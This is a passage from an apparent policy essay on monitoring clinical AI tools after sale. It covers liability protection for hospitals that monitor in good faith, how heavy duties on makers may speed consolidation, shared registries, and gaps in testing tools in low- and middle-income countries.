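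Lawmakers could protect hospitals that monitor in good faith and act on what they find within a set time. The protection should not let hospitals withhold the results from an injured patient, who may have no other way to learn that the tool was failing. Requiring hospitals to monitor would also weaken their incentive to avoid checking, because a hospital could no longer defend itself by saying it hadn't checked.

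Heavy duties on makers also have drawbacks. *Beyond the Algorithm*, from the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the FDA's emphasis on oversight throughout a device's life favours vendors already equipped for regulation and speeds up consolidation. It also describes liability for harm from adaptive algorithms as unresolved. A hospital with fewer suppliers to choose from would have less power to negotiate the licence terms it needs for monitoring. Shared registries could limit consolidation by letting small makers buy access to monitoring instead of building their own systems.

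The burden of monitoring is heaviest where there is no local system to share it. Lunde warns that FDA clearance often makes it possible to sell a tool worldwide, including in low- and middle-income countries where nobody has tested it on local patients. A US registry would not detect a failure there. If only the maker has the money to monitor the tool in those countries, a buyer could require it to do so as a condition of the sale.
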